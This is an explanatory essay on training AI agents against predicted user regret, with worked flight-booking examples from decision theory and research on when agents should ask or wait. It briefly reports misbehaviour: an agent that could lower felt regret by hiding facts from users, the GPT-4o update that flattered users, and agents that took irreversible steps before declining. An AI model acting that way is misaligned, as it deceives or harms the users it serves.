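# Predicted user regret as a training target for AI agents

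## What regret means, and why it matters for agents that act

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on a person's behalf. It can search files, send messages, book travel and spend money. Developers shape its behaviour by choosing a *training target*, the quantity that training increases or decreases. Common targets reflect what users ask for, or how pleased they are when the work ends. Another candidate is predicted user regret, where a model forecasts how much the user will later regret an action and training reduces that forecast.

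A student might tell an agent to write an email asking a professor for clarification about a project, and to send it once it is ready. The agent, which can read the student's meeting notes and project files, writes a polite, accurate email and sends it. An hour later, the student rereads the email, sees that it mentions a teammate's missed deadline, and wishes the agent had held the draft, even though the agent did exactly what the student told it to do.

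The teammate and the hour's delay are invented, but the task comes from *Assistant or Actor?* (2026). Pochampally, An and Chen gave it to 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech, who used a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw and a test email account. One participant had told the agent to send the email but still thought the agent should have stopped before sending it, "because I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context".

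### Four senses of regret

*Felt regret*, which the student has at three o'clock, is the unpleasant judgment, made after a choice, that choosing differently would have been better. *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined* (Fernandez-Duque and Landers, 2008) uses the psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg's definition of regret as "a negative, cognitively based emotion". The cognitive part is the comparison, since the student can only regret the email by picturing another course of action and thinking it better, whereas a person can be sad without comparing anything.

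*Anticipated regret* is the regret a person predicts before acting. At two o'clock, before giving the instruction, the student might imagine the professor reading a clumsy message, predict how bad that would feel, and ask to see a draft. Psychologists measure this separately from felt regret. Fernandez-Duque and Landers had some participants lose a pricing game while others only imagined losing it, and both groups marked their regret on the same 225-millimetre line. Studies have found that people can either overestimate or underestimate how much regret they will feel.

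*Predicted regret* is also a forecast, but a model makes it. Given the draft, the notes and the recipient, a model might estimate a 30% chance that this student will report regret within a day. That forecast could be better than the student's own, because the model's input includes the sentence about the teammate, which the student has not read yet. It could also be worse, since the model may have no information about how well the student and the professor get on.

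*Calculated regret* is the payoff of the best available option minus the payoff of the one chosen. Suppose the email as sent is worth 4 to the student, on some scale of how well things turn out, and the same email after a quick review would have been worth 10. The calculated regret is 6. If the student never rereads the email and the professor silently thinks less of the team, felt regret is zero but calculated regret is still 6. In machine learning papers, "low regret" for an algorithm nearly always means low calculated regret.

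The difference matters for training because an agent could lower felt regret either by choosing better actions or by keeping the student from learning what the email said or that there was an alternative. Hiding either fact would not lower calculated regret. Anyone who proposes regret as a target therefore has to specify which kind they mean and what the user will know when reporting it.

### Regret and disappointment

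Suppose instead that the professor falls ill and answers no email for two weeks. The student is unhappy, but the agent could not have done anything to get a reply. This is disappointment, a bad outcome when no better choice was available.

Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues (1998), in *Emotional Reactions to the Outcomes of Decisions*, take the distinction between regret and disappointment from economic theories of the 1980s. Regret comes from comparing the outcome with what another action would have brought in the same circumstances, while disappointment comes from comparing it with what the same action would have brought in other circumstances. In their example, someone chooses between two gambles whose payoffs depend on which of four equally likely events occurs, takes the second gamble and receives $25. The person has reason to be disappointed, because the second gamble would have paid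 $50 or $100 under two of the other events. But the first gamble would have paid nothing under the event that did occur, so calculated regret is zero.

People seem to distinguish regret from disappointment roughly by whether they imagine changing their own actions or the situation. In one experiment by Zeelenberg and colleagues, 130 students recalled an episode of intense regret or intense disappointment and then listed changes that would have undone it. The regret group mostly changed their own actions, while the disappointment group mostly changed something about the situation. In a second experiment, 50 people read the same story about an unwelcome event. Those told to undo it by changing the character's actions reported more regret than disappointment, and those told to change the situation reported the reverse. The second result is more useful because the experimenters chose which change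 each person imagined, so it is evidence that the imagined change affects the emotion.

Regret and disappointment still overlap a good deal. In a study reported in *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000), people rated remembered episodes on a nine-point scale. The wish to undo the event averaged 7.71 for regret and 6.89 for disappointment. The urge to correct one's mistake differed more, at 6.80 for regret and 4.89 for disappointment. Dissatisfied customers who felt regret tended to switch to another provider, while those who felt disappointment tended to complain, so a complaint about an agent is weak evidence of regret. Asking users directly may not settle the matter either. Fernandez-Duque and Landers note that some researchers argue that direct questions about regret fail to separate it from disappointment.

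The distinction affects what an agent can learn from training. Regret over the teammate's deadline is about something the agent could have done differently, but disappointment over the professor's illness is not. If training penalised the agent for that disappointment, the agent might learn to avoid tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Delegation adds a complication that the older psychology did not have to face, because it divides responsibility between the user and the agent. Regret goes with responsibility. In the experiments that Zeelenberg and colleagues review, people ascribed more regret to someone who had chosen a bad outcome than to someone who had received it at random. In the email example, the student chose to delegate and the agent chose the words. The student may think "I should have written it myself" or "it should have shown me the draft." Both are regrets, but only the second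 compares the agent's action with another action open to the agent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models can weaken people's control over their own lives, is similarly strict and counts regret only when the user ties it to the AI's influence on something they have already done.

### The rival targets

*Stated preference* is what the user says they want before the action. At two o'clock, the student says they want an email written and sent to the professor. Every task comes with a stated preference, so nobody has to collect it separately, and it comes from the person with the authority to decide. But people leave things out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files, an outcome hardly anyone would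 think to rule out in advance.

*Immediate satisfaction* is the user's rating at the end of the interaction, before the consequences are known. At three minutes past two, the student sees that the agent has sent the email and clicks a thumbs-up. Such ratings depend heavily on the question. Pochampally and colleagues collected ratings straight after each task, and the email task averaged 3.70 out of 5 for success but 4.65 for wanting the agent to ask before acting. An immediate rating can therefore capture some objections if someone asks about them, but not what the student only discovers at three.

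Users give a *hindsight rating* later still, after seeing the consequences or a simulation of them. It is broader than a *regret label*, which records a sign, in what a user says or does, that they regret a particular action. The student whose professor fell ill might give the whole episode a poor hindsight rating but regret nothing the agent did.

### How a language model learns from human feedback

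A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but not a good assistant, so developers train it further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method in three steps. First, developers train the model on examples of requests with good answers until it reliably answers in the same manner. Second, people judge its answers, usually by choosing the better of two answers to the same request, though they may also rate a single answer with a thumbs up or down or a score from one to five. A separate model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these judgments and gives any new answer a single number. Third, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward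 model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons.

The reward model's score only approximates what people want, and Lambert warns that training too hard against such an approximation gives bad results. He also estimates that a fairly small contract for the human judgments costs about $500,000. But the method lets developers choose which judgments to collect and when. If they collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings at three minutes past two, the reward model learns to predict immediate satisfaction, but if they collect regret labels at three o'clock, or three weeks later, it learns to predict regret. It can then score the next student's email for likely regret before the agent sends it.

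Human feedback is now only one part of this later training. Developers also reward results that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. A program can easily confirm that an agent sent the email, but it is much harder to check whether the student will be glad it was sent.

OpenAI has described what can happen when training gives more weight to users' immediate satisfaction. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. Because several changes went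 in together, the effect of the new reward can't be isolated, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. The results of earlier trials may be more telling, because the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so their immediate satisfaction did not reveal the problem.

### Why irreversible actions are different

An *irreversible action* is one that can't be undone, or can be undone only with great difficulty or expense. The *Model Spec* gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. The student can send the professor a second email to explain the first, but the professor has still read the first one. A traveller can often recover part of a fare, but still loses the fee.

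When an AI only gives advice, the user can catch a mistake before it affects anything outside the conversation. A student who dislikes a chatbot's draft, for instance, can delete it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that agents remove this safeguard, because the effects of a sent message, a payment or a deleted record persist whatever the agent does next. They add that an early irreversible step narrows the corrections available later. For example, in a request from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. If the agent cancels first and the next flight turns out to be full, no later step can fix the mistake. *AgentAbstain* also found that some agents took the irreversible step and only then declared that they were declining the task.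 *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of such failures, notes that users may get control back only after the consequential action has begun or finished.

A thumbs-down on a bad draft can help the user who gives it, because the agent can make a better second attempt. Once the agent has sent an email, a regret label comes too late to help that student. The label can only help later users, and only if a model learns from it to recognise similar cases before the agent acts.

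A simpler remedy would be to make agents pause before risky steps, without forecasting regret. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tried a version of this on 144 scenarios and seven families of models. Checks outside the model blocked 87.5 to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75 to 92% for usability on tasks that the user had authorised. These are good results for a preliminary trial, and any regret-based method should be compared with them. But in the email case no information is missing and nothing needs verifying, so only the check on the user's approval could apply. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tie that check to the type of tool, so it would stop the email that the student will regret and also the hundred that no one will regret, whereas a good forecast of regret could tell them apart.

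### A test between the targets

Suppose an agent can send the email, show the draft first, or ask which notes to leave out. We can rank these actions by stated preference, immediate satisfaction or predicted regret. Researchers could collect many such situations, find out how well each action would have served the user, and see which ranking best matches the results.

Testing this is difficult. If researchers measured success only by felt regret, predicted regret would win by construction. They would also need other evidence, such as money lost, hours spent on repairs, or the judgment of users who have seen how the alternatives would have gone. Each user also experiences only one of the actions, so researchers have to simulate the outcomes of the others or estimate them from comparable users randomly assigned a different action.

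Regret can also take a long time to appear. A user may regret an email within the hour, but perhaps not regret a deleted file for years. According to the research that Zeelenberg and colleagues review, regrets about actions hurt more in the short run, while regrets about inaction hurt more in the long run. Labels collected after an hour might therefore bias an agent towards holding back, even when the user would later wish it had acted. The question, then, is which training target best ranks an agent's possible actions by how well they serve the user, and how much data and waiting each target requires.

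## Regret in decision theory, with a worked example

Economists and statisticians have studied regret formally since the early 1950s. Their work shows when ranking actions by regret gives the same answer as ranking them by expected payoff, and when it doesn't. One example can illustrate most of these results.

A user asks an agent to book a flight for a business trip that is worth $1,000 to the user and has a 0.8 probability of going ahead. The agent can buy a non-refundable ticket for $300, or a flexible ticket for $420, which the airline will refund in full if the trip is off. It can also wait until the evening, when the user will be out of meetings and can say whether the trip is on, but the fare will have risen to $450 by then.

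| Option | Payoff if trip goes ahead | Payoff if cancelled | Expected payoff | Regret if trip goes ahead | Regret if cancelled | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable ticket | 700 | −300 | 500 | 0 | 300 | 60 |
| Flexible ticket | 580 | 0 | 464 | 120 | 0 | 96 |
| Waiting to ask | 550 | 0 | 440 | 150 | 0 | 120 |

For simplicity, one dollar counts as one unit of *utility*, decision theorists' measure of how good an outcome is for someone. The expected payoff of the non-refundable ticket is then 0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × (−300) = 500.

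The regret columns give calculated regret. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) defines regret relative to a *menu*, the list of options under comparison. Each option has a separate regret for each state of the world, here whether or not the trip goes ahead. If the trip goes ahead, the non-refundable ticket has the best payoff, 700, so the flexible ticket has a regret of 700 − 580 = 120. If the trip is off, the best payoff on the menu is 0, so the non-refundable ticket has a regret of 0 − (−300) = 300.

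### Expected regret gives the same ranking as expected payoff

The non-refundable ticket has the highest expected payoff and the lowest expected regret, and waiting comes last on both. The agreement is no accident, because in every row the two figures add up to 560. That is what a clairvoyant would earn on average, by buying the cheap ticket whenever the trip was going ahead and nothing otherwise (0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 0). In general:

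expected regret of an action = expected payoff of the best choice in hindsight − expected payoff of the action

The agent's choice doesn't affect the first term, so minimising the difference means maximising the last term. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) states that, for anyone who can assign definite probabilities to the possible states, minimising expected regret is equivalent to maximising expected payoff.

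If developers trained one agent to lower average calculated regret and another to raise average payoff, using the same probabilities and payoffs, both would end up buying the same tickets. This is a problem for a simple version of the proposal to train agents on regret. A regret target can lead to different behaviour only if it gives large regrets more than proportional weight, or if a label collected later contains information that the original estimate lacked.

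This information could change which ticket the agent buys. Suppose the agent estimates that a cancelled trip costs $300, the price of the ticket, but users who have had to cancel report a greater loss because they also had to explain the wasted fare to an employer and spend an afternoon on the claim form. If the true cost is nearer $600, the expected payoff of the non-refundable ticket falls to 440 and the flexible ticket becomes the better buy. But a rating of overall satisfaction, collected from the same users at the same late date, could contain the same information. The improvement comes from asking later, so any honest hindsight rating would provide it.

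Regret may still have a practical advantage when labels are scarce, because it removes some of the effect of luck. The payoff of the non-refundable ticket varies between 700 and −300 depending on the trip, while its regret varies only between 0 and 300. The flexible ticket's payoff varies by 580 and its regret by 120. The gap between the two tickets is 36 on either measure, but in this example estimating it equally well would take about thirteen times as many payoff reports as regret reports. The calculation assumes that users can say exactly how much better the best alternative would have been, which is difficult.

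Regret has another sense in online learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm makes a long series of choices and learns as it goes. *Cumulative regret* is the total amount by which the algorithm's payoffs fall short of those of a benchmark, often the best single option applied in every round. An algorithm with low cumulative regret does nearly as well as the benchmark over the whole series, but it can still make individual choices that a user would badly regret.

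### Minimax regret

The analysis so far assumes that the agent knows the probability that the trip will go ahead. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage set out a rule for choosing without that probability. The rule, *minimax regret*, selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is 300 for the non-refundable ticket, 120 for the flexible ticket and 150 for waiting, so the rule selects the flexible ticket.

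Maximin, an older and more pessimistic rule, chooses the option with the best worst-case payoff. Here it ranks the flexible ticket, waiting, and doing nothing equally, because each has a worst-case payoff of 0. Minimax regret ranks doing nothing below the other two, because an agent that never books a flight has a regret of 700 if the trip goes ahead. Missed opportunities count as regrets, so a regret rule does not automatically make an agent overly cautious.

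The obvious objection to minimax regret is that it ignores probabilities even when they are available. If the trip were 99% certain, the rule would still favour the flexible ticket, although its expected regret would be about 119, against 3 for the non-refundable one. Lim and Park describe a way to see how far a minimax choice departs from a decision maker's beliefs. Any minimax-regret rule that comes from an equilibrium of an imagined game against nature is also the best choice under some set of probabilities, called the *least favourable prior*. In the ticket example, that prior gives the trip a probability of 300/420, or about 0.71, at which the two tickets have equal expected payoffs. The minimax choice therefore amounts to booking as though the trip had a 71% chance of going ahead. That may be reasonable if nothing is known about the trip, but it is hard to defend if the user's calendar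 shows that four in five such trips go ahead.

Lim and Park are more worried about what happens when evidence arrives. A drug regulator might choose and publish an approval rule that minimises the worst possible regret, then find the trial data unconvincing and reject a drug that satisfies the rule. Someone who maximises expected payoff and updates their probabilities in the standard way never faces this conflict, because the plan that looked best beforehand still looks best once the data are in. With minimax regret, there may be no natural way to update. This is a serious drawback for an agent that takes many steps and learns something at each one.

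### Regret theory and the curved Q

Minimax regret is a rule for how people should choose, but the economists who took up regret in the 1980s mostly wanted to describe how people behave, and in particular why they depart from expected utility. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, suggested that these departures appear when outcomes are measured by money alone, because people also mind feeling regret and might give up some financial return to avoid it. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a very similar theory in the same year.

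In the simple form of their *regret theory*, a person prefers option A to option B if

p₁ × Q(utility of A in state 1 − utility of B in state 1) + p₂ × Q(utility of A in state 2 − utility of B in state 2) + … ≥ 0

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the states. (If the sum is exactly zero, the person is indifferent.) The function Q converts a difference in utility into its weight in the decision, including the regret or rejoicing that goes with it. It treats gains and losses symmetrically, so that Q(−100) = −Q(100). Loomes and Sugden took the utilities inside it to be what a person would get from an outcome that simply arrived, without any choice on their part.

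If Q is a straight line, the formula reduces to expected utility. Its predictions can differ from expected utility's when Q is *convex*, meaning that it gets steeper as the difference grows, so that one difference of 200 weighs more than two differences of 100. In the ticket example, the non-refundable ticket is 120 better than the flexible one if the trip goes ahead and 300 worse if it doesn't. The person therefore buys the flexible ticket if 0.2 × Q(300) is greater than 0.8 × Q(120), which is true when a difference of 300 weighs more than four times as much as a difference of 120. With a straight Q it weighs only 2.5 times as much, so the person buys the non-refundable ticket. If Q squares the difference, it weighs 6.25 times as much, so the person buys the flexible one.

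If a developer squares each regret before averaging, the flexible ticket comes out best, as it did under minimax regret. The expected squared regrets are 18,000 for the non-refundable ticket, 11,520 for the flexible ticket and 18,000 for waiting. The flexible ticket's expected payoff is 36 lower than the non-refundable ticket's, which is what the user gives up, on average, to avoid the chance of a large regret.

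A convex Q can make an agent gamble as well as make it cautious. Suppose the airline sells a $5 raffle ticket with a 1% chance of an upgrade worth $300. The buyer loses $2 on average, so an agent with a linear Q wouldn't buy the ticket. If Q squares the difference, the 1% chance of being $295 better off outweighs the 99% chance of being $5 worse off, and the agent buys it. Regret theory can explain why the same people buy insurance and gamble, and an agent trained on strongly curved regret could learn to do both.

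Researchers had long tested the theory's predictions without measuring Q, so whether people's Q is convex remained an open question. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, made the first direct measurement, with 82 students in Rotterdam. They first found, for each student, a series of money amounts evenly spaced in utility. For the median student, the series began at €200 and €390 and ended at €1,220. They then found the probabilities that made the student indifferent between gambles built from these amounts. One gamble might come out two steps ahead with probability p, while the other came out one step ahead with probability 1 − p. If Q is a straight line, the student should be indifferent when p is one third. If Q is convex, the two-step advantage counts for more than twice as much as the one-step advantage, so the student should be indifferent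 at a smaller p.

Q was mostly convex, both for individual students and for the group, though the students also made some choices that regret theory could not explain. Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, likewise found that most people were averse to regret, but their attitudes to risk did not follow the theory's predictions. Feedback on how things turned out also affected their attitudes to both risk and regret. The curvature is probably real, but these results don't establish its size for a given user and kind of decision, so a developer who simply squared the regrets would be guessing.

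There is also a dispute about whether the curvature should guide decisions at all. Bell thought that including regret might make expected utility theory a more convincing guide to what people ought to choose and a better predictor of what they do choose. Others see regret as a distortion to remove. Bleichrodt and colleagues take no side, and point out that their method is useful either way, since it separates what people think of the outcomes from the effect of regret. An agent's developer can't stay neutral. If the user would really suffer from a wasted $300, that suffering belongs in the payoff, but if the user would get over it by the next morning, paying $36 to prevent it looks like a mistake.

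### How the menu changes the answer

The airline now offers a non-refundable package with a hotel and a conference pass. Its payoff is 1,000 if the trip goes ahead and −900 if it doesn't. The tickets are unchanged, but every option's regret if the trip goes ahead is now measured against 1,000.

| Option | Regret if trip goes ahead | Regret if cancelled | Largest regret | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
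| Non-refundable ticket | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Flexible ticket | 420 | 0 | 420 | 336 |
| Waiting to ask | 450 | 0 | 450 | 360 |
| Package | 0 | 900 | 900 | 180 |

Minimax regret rejects the package, whose largest regret is 900. Yet it no longer picks the flexible ticket. It switches to the non-refundable one. Adding an option that the rule turns down has reversed its choice between two others. Squared regret makes the same switch. Expected regret doesn't, because the package adds exactly 240 to the expected regret of each original option and leaves their order alone. (It does favour the package, whose expected payoff is 620. A user who would never risk $900 on a trip that might fall through has a utility scale on which losing $900 is much worse than the example assumes.)

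Some people find this *menu dependence* natural, since regret depends on a comparison with the alternatives, and those have changed. But it creates practical problems for an agent. A travel site lists hundreds of fares, and someone has to decide which count as alternatives. A seller could also add a spectacular but risky offer, expecting nobody to take it, to move agents from one ordinary fare to another.

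When choices come in sequence, an agent that minimizes regret can reverse its own plan. Suppose that on Monday the agent declines the package and plans to buy the non-refundable ticket on Tuesday. By Tuesday the package is no longer available, so the agent recalculates regret using the remaining options and buys the flexible ticket, even though it has learned nothing new about the trip. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) gives a simpler example, in which a diner changes plans once only two dishes remain, because stir-fry now has a regret of 2 and rice a regret of 3.

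Halpern and Leung trace such reversals to the treatment of *forgone opportunities*, options that the decision maker's own earlier actions have ruled out. Economists usually drop these from the menu because they consider it irrational to care about what is no longer possible. Halpern and Leung show that dropping them can produce procrastination. A student with an exam in two days plans to play today and study tomorrow, but plays again when tomorrow comes. If forgone opportunities stay on the menu and no new information arrives, a person who minimises regret will not reverse their plans in this way. If new information does arrive, keeping them is necessary but not sufficient to prevent reversals.

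Training an agent gives a stronger reason to keep forgone opportunities in the comparison, because leaving them out could reward the agent for closing off alternatives. If a developer calculated regret only against the options still open at the moment of purchase, an agent that let both cheaper fares expire would have zero regret, since only the $450 ticket would be left. Measured against the original menu, the same delay has an expected regret of 120. The menu should therefore include at least everything that was open when the user handed over the task.

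### Preferences that go round in a circle

Regret theory's best-known oddity appears when someone compares options two at a time. The user's meeting is equally likely to end at noon, three or six, and three tickets suit these times differently.

| Ticket | Ends at noon | Ends at three | Ends at six |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| B | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| C | 300 | 100 | 200 |

Each ticket pays 100, 200 or 300 with equal probability, so anyone who cares only about payoffs and their odds should be indifferent between them. But A is 200 better than B if the meeting ends at six, and 100 worse if it ends at noon or three. With a convex Q, one difference of 200 outweighs two of 100, so the person prefers A to B. By the same reasoning they prefer B to C, and C to A, which makes their preferences *intransitive*.

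The usual objection is that a person with intransitive preferences can be exploited. Someone who holds B would pay a dollar to swap it for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B, and would end up with the original ticket and three dollars less. Many theorists regard this *money pump* as enough to disqualify regret theory as advice.

Loomes and Sugden disagree. They argue that having A after turning down B is a different experience from having A after turning down C, so the three pairwise preferences do not contradict each other. The person would not necessarily keep trading, either. The money pump assumes that they treat each swap as a fresh choice between two tickets, but after the first trade or two they know that all three are available. *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (Loomes and Sugden, 1987) extends the theory to choices among more than two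 actions, and shows that under the extended theory a person with intransitive pairwise preferences neither cycles forever nor loses everything to a money pump. This answers the bankruptcy objection, but it does not settle what an agent should do when it sees the options one pair at a time, perhaps on different days, and has no record of the earlier ones.

Bleichrodt and colleagues report that experimenters have commonly observed the kind of cycle regret theory predicts, but it is less clear that regret explains these cycles. They describe work by Chris Starmer and Sugden which found that *event-splitting* could explain much of the apparent support for regret theory. People give an event more weight when they see it as two smaller events, so "the trip is off" might count for less than "the client cancels" and "the user falls ill" listed separately. Later experiments that controlled for this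 still found intransitive choices about as often, but some changes to the layout of the options made the cycles less common. Some of what looks like regret may therefore come from how the options are displayed.

Cycles would also cause a technical problem. A standard reward model gives each action a single number, and ranking actions by those numbers can't produce a cycle. If users' regrets did cycle, no such model could reproduce them, however much data it had. A model that could would have to take the rejected alternatives as input too.

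### When to act, ask or wait

So far, the agent has had to choose between tickets without being able to reach the user. Suppose instead that the user already knows whether the trip is on and can answer a message before the fare rises. The agent could then ask and buy the $300 ticket only if the answer is yes, for an expected payoff of 560. Buying without asking has an expected payoff of 500. Decision theorists call the difference, 60, the *value of information*.

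That 60 is also the expected regret of the non-refundable ticket. The lowest expected regret among the options always equals the value of perfect information, because both measure the expected difference in payoff between the best choice now and the best choice with hindsight. Calculated regret doesn't change the ranking of the tickets, but it can help the agent decide whether to ask the user a question before booking. Suppose two bookings each have an expected payoff of 500, but one has an expected regret of 60 and the other 2. If interrupting the user costs the equivalent of $20, the agent should consider asking a question in the first case and book without asking in the second.

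Real answers are rarely perfect. Suppose the user can only say "it looks firm" or "it looks doubtful", and the two replies are equally likely. The first raises the probability of the trip to 0.95, and the second lowers it to 0.65. After the first reply the agent buys the non-refundable ticket, with an expected payoff of $650. After the second it buys the flexible one, with an expected payoff of $377. The average is $513.50, which is $13.50 more than the $500 the agent can expect without asking, so it should not ask if the question costs $20.

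A question can also be informative but have no value for the decision. The two tickets are equally good when the probability of the trip is about 0.71. If the possible replies would move the probability to 0.85 or 0.75, the agent learns something about the trip but buys the non-refundable ticket either way. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to interrupt someone, because a question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does and the change would matter.

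Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this rule into language-model agents in *Value of Information*. The model estimates how likely each possible user intention is, simulates answers to candidate questions, and calculates how much each question would improve the final decision. It subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, then asks the question with the highest remaining value, and acts once no question's value exceeds the penalty. The researchers tested the rule on four kinds of task. In one, the agent saw a user's choices in five earlier rounds of flight selection and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. Across the range of penalties, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

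In a guessing game that mixed identifying animals, worth 1 point each, with diagnosing diseases, worth 10, the rule scored 5.01 when each question deducted 0.05 points, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. When each question deducted 0.20 points, the rule scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule should never do worse on average than asking nothing, so the most likely explanation is that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. The researchers also found its probabilities less reliable for the medical cases. The rule needs accurate forecasts, as would any agent that decided when to interrupt by predicting regret.

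The penalty for interrupting the user is also hard to estimate. Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to every question and acknowledged that this was a simplification. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds penalties for questions that are hard to read or that the agent could have avoided. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats asking a question mid-task as a value-of-information problem in which timing matters. It cites earlier studies of office work and computer use, which found that badly timed interruptions take time to recover from and can affect how well a task turns out.

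Waiting involves a similar calculation, except that the downside is a lost opportunity instead of a demand on someone's attention. If the fare stayed at $300 until the evening, waiting would be worth 560, the same as an instant and perfect answer. The extra 60 over buying now is the *option value* of keeping the choice open. Each dollar the fare rises reduces this value by 80 cents, since the user pays the higher fare only if the trip goes ahead. Waiting is therefore better than buying the non-refundable ticket as long as the fare rises by less than $75. Here it rises by $150, so waiting is worse than buying now.

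The flexible ticket offers the same option to decide later, for $120 more than the cheap fare. It too would be worth buying if the premium were below $75. If the trip had only a 60% chance of happening, the right to cancel would save 0.4 × 300 = $120 on average and cost 0.6 × 120 = $72, so the flexible ticket would be the right choice. The option has value only because the cheap ticket is irreversible. If the airline refunded every fare in full, the agent could book the cheapest ticket at once, and waiting would have no benefit.

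Under the full rule, the agent compares the expected payoffs of acting now, asking, and waiting, and chooses the highest. The value of acting now is the best expected payoff given present information. The value of asking is the average of the best expected payoffs after each possible answer, minus a penalty for interrupting the user. The value of waiting is calculated the same way, using the information that will arrive later and subtracting the loss from the delay. In the ticket example, acting gives 500 and waiting gives 440. Asking gives 560 minus the interruption penalty if the user knows the answer for certain and can give it at once.

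In practice an agent may be able to do more than one of these things at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that lacks one piece of information. The agent can search the available records, ask a person who is only sometimes free, or continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. The model assigns separate costs to notifying the person, the person's time in answering, each search, and delay. When the agent has nothing left to do but find the missing information, the best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches. In one numerical example, the agent asks at once if a notification costs 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

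An agent can be right to ask sooner when it has other work to do, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply, and a search would only delay that work. For example, an agent booking a whole trip should ask about the dates early and compare hotels in the meantime. An agent with nothing else to do would lose time waiting, so it should try a promising search first.

The agent in this model can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. Under the best policy, this extra option can't raise the total cost. In one case it lowers the expected cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, because being able to withdraw a question lowers the expected cost of asking it. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should not judge agents only by how rarely they ask. However, the model assumes that people's answers and successful searches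 are always correct, which makes both asking and searching look better than they are.

When several agents share one person, the order in which the person answers their questions also matters. Wang and colleagues give an example with an urgent task A, whose missing fact is probably in the records, and a less urgent task B, whose missing fact probably isn't. With only these two, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first and leave A's agent to search. The order reverses because the third task competes for the person's time, which changes what the person gives up by answering each question. The travel package also caused a reversal, but it did so without changing anything about either ticket.

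A convex Q also affects how often an agent should interrupt. In the example where the user can answer at once and with certainty, an agent that maximises expected payoff should ask only if the interruption costs less than $60. An agent that follows regret theory with a Q that squares each difference would prefer asking to buying either ticket at any cost up to $80. Training on curved regret would therefore produce an agent that interrupts more, including in cases where the user's expected payoff would be higher if the agent just bought the ticket.

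## Does later regret have authority over earlier wishes?

In the ticket example, the user's payoffs were fixed, but people change what they want over months or years. Suppose that after a breakup a user tells an agent to delete every photo from the relationship, including the backups, and regrets it three years later. Perhaps the user has discovered that the folders also held the only pictures of a grandmother who has since died. Or perhaps the user knew exactly what the folders contained, but is no longer angry and now wants the photos. The regret label could be the same in both cases.

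The argument for training on such labels has two premises and a conclusion:

1. After an action, the user knows more about its consequences than before.
2. Someone who knows more is a better judge of whether the action served the user.
3. Therefore, the user's later regret is better evidence of what served them than their earlier instruction, or their satisfaction on the spot.

The first premise is usually true, with some exceptions. The later user has seen what happened after the photos were deleted, but not what would have happened if they had been kept, and may have forgotten how much the photos hurt to look at. People also tend to think worse of a sensible decision if it went badly, an error psychologists call *outcome bias*. Later evidence can also be misleading. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, imagines an expedition that will produce plenty of false signs of a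 great discovery, so the explorer will come home mistakenly glad to have gone.

The second premise is more doubtful, because it assumes that the earlier and later user want the same things. Most of the philosophical argument is about cases where they want different things.

### Deferring to a better-informed self

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, defends a principle he names after Edith Piaf, the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien". A rational person, he suggests, should not be able to foresee regretting their own decisions. His formal version, *Desire Reflection*, applies to any option X:

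desirability of X now = expected desirability of X later

The principle allows tastes to change. Someone can prefer bananas today and know that they will prefer oranges tomorrow. But they can't rationally want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning they will want an orange for that same lunch. Such a person might pay 10 cents today to change their lunch order and another 10 cents tomorrow to change it back. Arntzenius grants that they could foresee this and refuse the first trade, as could someone with circular preferences facing a money pump, but he still finds the foreseeable reversal worrying.

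For the rest of his argument he needs only a weaker principle, that new evidence alone should not produce a foreseeable reversal. He asks the reader to imagine a friend who starts with the same beliefs and utilities, then learns something more, and may give advice but not reveal what they learned. Surely one should take the advice. A future self who differs only in having learned more is in the same position as the friend. This is a strong argument for heeding regret about the grandmother's pictures, but it doesn't apply to the user who has merely stopped being angry, because that user's utilities have changed.

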